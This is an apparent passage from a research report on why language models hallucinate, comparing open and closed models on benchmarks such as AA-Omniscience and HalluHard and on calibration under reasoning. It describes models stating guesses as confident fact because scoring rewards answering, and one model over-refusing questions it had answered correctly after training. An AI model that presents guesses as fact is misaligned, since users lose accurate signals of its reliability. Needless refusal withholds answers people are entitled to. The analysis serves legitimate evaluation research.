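Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found less benefit on harder factual questions. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, so their results can be compared. The first number in each pair is for the ordinary model and the second is for the reasoning model.

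| Question set | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72% → 73% | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| NonambigQA | 52% → 49% | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.20 |
| FreshQA | 35% → 36% | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| SimpleQA | 5% → 7% | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.70 |

Reasoning improved calibration on the two sets where the model could answer about half the questions or more. On the other two, it made the model more overconfident. This makes sense if reasoning helps a model use its stored knowledge but can also make it confident in a guess when it has stored nothing useful.

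The comparison on the two harder sets is not quite fair to the reasoning model, because Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on questions that a model attempted. The ordinary model declined 2,492 questions and the reasoning model only 76, so the ordinary model may have avoided the questions on which it would have been most overconfident. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model, was better calibrated than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 on both sets, although part of its improvement on SimpleQA came from answering more questions correctly.

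Reasoning seems to help because the model goes back over alternatives. When Yoon and colleagues cut R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning on TriviaQA down to the steps that supported its answer, its calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Removing the part where the model discussed its own confidence had much less effect. Non-reasoning models also improved after seeing three examples of this style of reasoning, and GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The benefit grew with model size, which would favour the largest models, open or closed.

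#### Greater confidence in wrong verdicts

Reasoning can also make a detector more confident in its wrong answers. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested open models on detecting unsafe text and on finding answers that a supplied document did not support. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but it pushed the models' probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when the models were wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

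Reasoning before giving a verdict can be a problem for anyone who can tolerate very few false alarms. A Llama model trained to find unsupported answers caught 83% of them after reasoning, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. When Chegini and colleagues moved the cut-off to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught 35%. At that limit, models usually caught more if they gave their verdict without reasoning. The test supplied the evidence, so it shows how reasoning affects confidence but not whether it improves recall from memory.

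In the experiment by Davidson and colleagues, reasoning had mixed effects on closed models. When the reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, the share of false statements that GPT 5.4 Mini rejected fell from 54% to 43%, and the share of true statements it rejected fell from 29% to 9%. Its d′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.2, meaning it got better at telling true statements from false ones even though it rejected fewer of the false ones. GPT 5.4 changed in the same direction but less, and the two larger Gemini models hardly changed. More reasoning did not increase the share of facts that any of the models could produce.

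These were false statements written by the researchers, not the models' own errors. The evidence that reasoning helps models judge their own answers comes mainly from open models, so it gives little support to the idea that reasoning is a special strength of closed ones.

### Do models that know more make subtler errors?

Greater knowledge might not help self-detection, because a model with more stored knowledge may make errors that are harder to catch. It may give the wrong birthplace in an otherwise accurate biography, where a model with less knowledge would invent an unfamiliar actor's whole career. The results from *KGHaluBench* fit this pattern. Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of attempted answers did not fit the subject at all, compared with 12% for the larger closed models. But about 40% of the larger models' responses contained exactly one wrong fact.

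Related knowledge can also make a model more likely to accept a falsehood. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song had held a certain place in the US charts in a given week. Both models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same place in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten. A model that had never learned the charts would have no basis for confusing neighbouring weeks.

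On competition mathematics, training on reasoning made the remaining errors easier to separate from right answers for the 32-billion-parameter pair, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.81. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model's remaining errors harder to separate, because a measure of how well low confidence picks out wrong answers fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on the same test. But a random detector's score on this measure equals the share of wrong answers, which fell from 90% to 34%, so the reasoning model was much further above chance.

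The results of Kadavath and colleagues also go against the objection, since the larger models in their study both answered better and judged their own answers better. The objection is more persuasive for confident errors on familiar subjects, which were hard to detect in earlier work on small models.

A user may be better off with a model with more stored knowledge, even if it detects a smaller share of its own errors. Suppose a small model makes 500 errors in 1,000 answers and detects 60% of them, while a large one makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and detects 50%. The small model leaves 200 errors for the user to find, and the large one leaves 50.

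### How much of the gap this explains

The two best estimates come from *KGHaluBench*, where leaving out small open models removes more than half of the knowledge gap, and *MedHallu*, where supplying the facts removes about four fifths of the detection gap between two models. Size and knowledge therefore probably explain most of the difference on tests that rely on memory. Neither figure applies directly to HaluEval, where all the open models had about 7 billion parameters and some of the gap came from answer bias and unreadable replies.

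The labels "open" and "closed" describe who can download a model, so they do not themselves explain the gap. Publishing the parameters of Gemini 3.1 Pro would not change how many falsehoods it detects. The labels also predict performance poorly, because closed models are not always larger and better trained. GLM-4.5, an open model, showed more knowledge than several closed models in *KGHaluBench*, while GPT 5.4 Nano, a closed model, could not distinguish true basketball scores from false ones.

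Models also differ in post-training in ways that don't match the division between open and closed. In the test by Robertson and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions. Among OpenAI's closed models, GPT-5 Mini declined 50% and GPT-4.1 Mini declined 0.4%.

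## How far training to admit ignorance explains the gap

Post-training may explain why two models from the same company, such as GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, decline questions at such different rates. A model can give several answers similar probabilities and still state one as fact, because training rewarded it for answering. Two models with equal knowledge could therefore hallucinate at very different rates if their developers rewarded different behaviour.

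Training to admit ignorance can't directly explain HaluEval's result, because the test's only answer options were "Yes" and "No". It matters for tests that let a model decline to answer, and for ordinary use.

### What a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students sitting an exam that gives no credit for a blank. Guessing can only raise a score on such an exam. If developers use scores like this to choose between versions of a model, they will tend to keep one that guesses over one that admits ignorance.

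The expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the answer is right and L is the penalty for a wrong one. Abstaining scores 0. The table shows what an answer is worth under three penalties.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
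| 90% | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.60 |

Without a penalty, even a random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday is worth more than admitting ignorance. With a penalty of 1, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 only when it is above 75%. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. They conclude that another hallucination test would change little while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They would rather change established tests, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to penalize wrong answers and state in the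 prompt how confident a model should be before answering.

Stating the confidence threshold matters because the best behaviour depends on it. A model should abstain more often when the penalty for wrong answers is harsher, so no single model is best if the penalty isn't stated. When the prompt gives the threshold, a model can adjust to it, and researchers can check whether it answers fewer questions at 90% than at 50%.

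The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a score rewards. Kalai and colleagues did not compare two copies of a model trained under different scoring rules. In the 2026 version of the paper, they describe the reward for guessing as an inadvertent effect of accuracy-based evaluation. That effect should apply to open and closed models alike, since both compete on the same benchmarks. It can explain a gap between them only if some developers resist it more than others.

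### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Kalai and colleagues explain that if scaling all of a model's higher probabilities up or down brought them closer to the real frequencies, it would also lower the error that pretraining minimises, so training should already have made that change.

Reinforcement learning that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't have this effect. Suppose option B is the right answer to 60% of a certain kind of question, and the model can't tell which ones. It gets the most reward by choosing B every time. Training therefore pushes its probability of writing "B" towards 100%, although B is right only 60% of the time.

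OpenAI published an early example in its 2023 report on GPT-4, with charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

A poorly calibrated model can still have a usable signal of which answers are doubtful, even if it gives those answers anyway. If training raises one answer's probability from 60% to 90% and another's from 80% to 99%, the model becomes too confident in both but still ranks the second higher. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired a chatbot's calibration by dividing its raw scores by a single number, which could not have worked if training had destroyed the ranking.

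Some loss of calibration is desirable. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model that makes no errors can't be calibrated in the sense they use, because matching the training text includes spreading probability over plausible falsehoods. They also describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. On this basis, they reject the claims that hallucinations are inevitable and that only larger models can avoid them.

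Post-training no longer always makes calibration worse. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues described earlier, training a model to reason improved its calibration on easier factual questions but made it more overconfident on the hardest ones.

### A test that lets models say "I don't know"

The largest public comparison of how models respond when they don't know an answer comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models have no search tool or supplied text, so they must answer from internal knowledge.

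Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted. The prompt tells the model to admit ignorance because that is better than a wrong answer.

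Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers. If a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader is instructed to mark the question as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. A clearly labeled guess therefore doesn't count as a hallucination, even if it is wrong.

With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the three measures are:

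accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model states something false on the questions it does not get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of all the model's answers that are false, but a model with a rate of 86% can still be right more often than wrong.

The index deducts one point for an error, so answering raises a model's expected score when its chance of being right is above 50%. But the prompt doesn't state the size of the penalty, so a model could sensibly follow the instruction by answering only when it is 90% sure, and it would score lower as a result.

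#### From November 2025 to November 2026

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A year later, the best score was 54.

The table breaks down the answers of eight closed models. Artificial Analysis and news reports published two of the three measures for most of the models, and the remaining values come from the formulas. "Neither" combines partial answers and abstentions.

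| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Launch, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Launch, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Launch, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Spring 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
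| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1, late 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1, late 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The hallucination rates for spring 2026 come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, and the index scores come from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The two reports are consistent for GPT-5.5, whose 57% accuracy and 86% hallucination rate imply the published index score of 20.

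GPT-5.5 is wrong in 39% of its definite answers and Claude Opus 4.7 in 30%, a much smaller gap than the one between their hallucination rates, 86% and 36%. A user who asked both models the same questions would see more errors from GPT-5.5, but also more correct answers.

The newest results come from a revised version of the test, version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It leaves out questions that models had come to answer too easily, so most models score lower than before. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over the models of 2025 is therefore probably larger than the difference in scores.

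### Open and closed models in mixed order

These closed models alone range from 11% to 86%, which leaves little room for a simple rule about openness. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gave the following rates, citing the benchmark:

| Model | Access | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 48% |
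| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 94% |

The blog attributes the high rates to size, arguing that very large models never learned to admit ignorance. Fable 5 weakens that explanation, because the blog's list also describes it as one of the biggest models in the world, yet its rate is about half of DeepSeek's. The blog's other evidence is a single programming question that GLM-5.2 handled well and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not.

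Jackson and colleagues compared open models of many sizes and found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B was already an example in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). That open model had a hallucination rate of 51%, well below GPT-5's 81%, and a better index than larger versions of Kimi K2.

As of September 2026, the tiny open model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, at 1%. Two other small models, G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B, followed with 12% and 13%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index score, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%.

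The order changed again in Artificial Analysis' revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The closed Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. MiniCPM5-1B is not among the three lowest, perhaps because the company has not run it on the new questions.

Closed models have led on accuracy at each of these dates, which fits the knowledge advantage described in the previous section. The lowest hallucination rate has alternated between closed and open models. Rates also vary widely within one company. At the launch, Anthropic had the three lowest rates, and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. In the version 1.1 results, Google had the two lowest rates, while the figures for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 imply a rate of about 69%. Such quick reversals would be hard to explain by openness or size, and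 suggest that the differences come from choices in training.

### Why a low rate is not proof of self-detection

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%. Its index is also 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at the launch. They add that no tested model came close to declining everything, and that the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. MiniCPM5-1B may be a later exception. With about a billion parameters, it can store few of these facts, so it probably got its 1% hallucination rate by declining almost every question.

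Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. The table shows the results of four ways of deciding when to abstain.

| When the model abstains | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 400 | 600 | 0 | 100% | −20 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 400 |
| On 80% of questions, at random | 80 | 120 | 800 | 13% | −4 | 320 |
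| On 80% of its errors and 20% of its correct answers | 320 | 120 | 560 | 18% | +20 | 80 |

The random strategy uses no self-knowledge, yet it has a lower hallucination rate than the selective one. Both give 120 wrong answers. The selective strategy has the higher rate only because it gives 240 more correct answers, which the formula removes from the denominator.

This means that, oddly, a model's rate can rise when it learns more. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 67%, even though it makes no new errors. The index rises from 10 to 25, as it should.

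Artificial Analysis also includes accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, with weights of 10% and 5%. A model that always abstained would get full credit for avoiding hallucinations but none for accuracy, which is a poor strategy overall because accuracy has the higher weight.

To measure self-detection properly, researchers would make the model answer the questions it had declined, then count how many errors and how many correct answers it had withheld. In the example, the random strategy withholds 80% of each, so d′ is 0. The selective strategy withholds 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct answers, so d′ is about 1.7. The published results don't include forced answers.

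Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon's figures are good evidence of selective abstention. It gave a definite answer to about 63% of the questions, and about 93% of those answers were right. If it had declined questions at random, it should have been able to get about 93% of the whole set right by answering every question, but no model has got more than 68%.

Suppose that Carbon could have reached 70% accuracy by answering every question. If partial answers count as abstentions, it withheld about 85% of its potential errors and 16% of its potential correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. If it could have reached 80%, d′ would still be about 1.4. Carbon therefore seems able to tell which questions it can answer, and training has led it to act on that ability.

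Declining to answer a question is still different from rejecting a false statement that has already been written. Carbon may have relied partly on the subject or form of a question, the shortcuts that Seo and colleagues found. The scores also don't measure how well it would catch a confident error about something familiar.

### When every claim needs a source

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination in longer conversations. Its 950 opening questions covered legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers. Except in programming, the models being tested had to cite a source for each factual claim.

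A checking system then extracted claims from the answers, searched for the cited sources and read them in full where possible. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the system looked for invented packages, imports and functions, and a single invented item failed the whole answer. On a sample of research claims, the system agreed with human judgments of whether the source supported the claim 88% of the time, compared with 93% agreement between the two human annotators.

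The table shows the hallucination rates of seven models without web search.

| Model | Access | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Closed | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
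| DeepSeek-Chat | Open | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | Open | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | Open | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% | 80.1% |

Here the leading closed models are clearly ahead of the open ones, but the smaller closed models are not. The best closed model beat the best open model by 22 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse than GLM-4.7-thinking, and GPT-5-nano, at 85.1%, did worse than every open model in the study. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote many of the questions and did much of the judging, which may have favoured the company's models a little.

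Haiku's 79.5% on *HalluHard* contrasts sharply with its 26% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which was the lowest of any model when that benchmark launched. Most of the difference comes from the denominators. AA-Omniscience includes the many questions Haiku declined, which lowers its rate, while *HalluHard* counts only the claims a model makes. About 58% of Haiku's definite answers on AA-Omniscience were wrong, which is much closer to 79.5%.

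The tasks also differ. A model can easily answer a one-line question with "I don't know", but a request for an explanation with citations encourages it to keep writing and requires it to recall which source contains which detail. Even a true claim fails if the cited paper doesn't support it. On research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking cited a source that did not exist or was wrong for 28% of its claims, while for 74% the cited source did not support the content.

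Depending on the model, 3–20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation. AA-Omniscience can't detect this, because each of its questions stands alone.

Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. This suggests that missing or imprecise knowledge caused much of the problem, though the model could also have avoided many of the errors by abstaining more often. Within the GPT-5 family, the rate fell from 85.1% for the nano version to 75.9% for mini and 71.8% for the standard model, which is also consistent with missing knowledge as a cause.

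#### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues suspected that their main test mixed a model's ignorance with its tendency not to admit it, so they added 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers that do not exist, and others had the same wording but were about real, little-known ones. Models declined to answer questions about the invented works more often than questions about the real ones.

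The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to guess about an obscure real work than an invented one because its training text contains traces of the real work. This fits the finding that a familiar name can stop a model from refusing to answer. It also means that a high refusal rate on invented subjects, a common test of honesty, is a poor guide to how a model behaves on obscure real ones.

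GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer significantly more questions than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially about obscure works, whereas DeepSeek's models tended to decline fewer when they reasoned. Fan and colleagues propose that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. The difference may instead come from what the two companies rewarded when they trained their models to reason, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

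### Retraining open models to decline

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it to admit ignorance, so a gap that came only from this kind of training should be easy to close. In the refusal experiment by Cheang and colleagues, described earlier, Llama 3 8B was trained to refuse prompts that had led it to guess. It then refused most new prompts of that kind, but also more than a quarter of those it had answered correctly.

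Applying the measured refusal rates to all the prompts in the study gives a rough estimate of how the model would have scored on AA-Omniscience's metrics.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | about 2,470 |
| Wrong answers | 8,787 | about 2,340 |
| Refusals | 0 | about 7,480 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 24% |
| Index | −43 | +1 |

The model would have gone from guessing every time to a lower hallucination rate than any model had when AA-Omniscience launched, which would look like a big improvement on a leaderboard. But it would have lost nearly a third of its correct answers, and nearly half of its remaining answers would still be wrong. Its index would be only one point higher than if it had refused every question.

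Reinforcement learning can make models more selective about which problems they attempt. Yang and colleagues used it to train open models to hand difficult mathematics problems to a stronger model. Handing off a problem resembles abstaining, but mathematics doesn't test memory for facts, so the gain may not carry over to questions about birthdays or court cases.

Training can also reduce abstention. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Song and others warn that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. The incentive argument predicts this effect when the reward counts only correct answers.

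In the Llama 3 experiment, the best detector that used the model's hidden states caught slightly more of the guesses than the retrained model refused. It also wrongly flagged only about 8% of the correct answers, compared with 29.5% for the retrained model. The hidden states therefore contained a better signal of missing knowledge than the refusals did, and better training might have helped the model use more of that signal.
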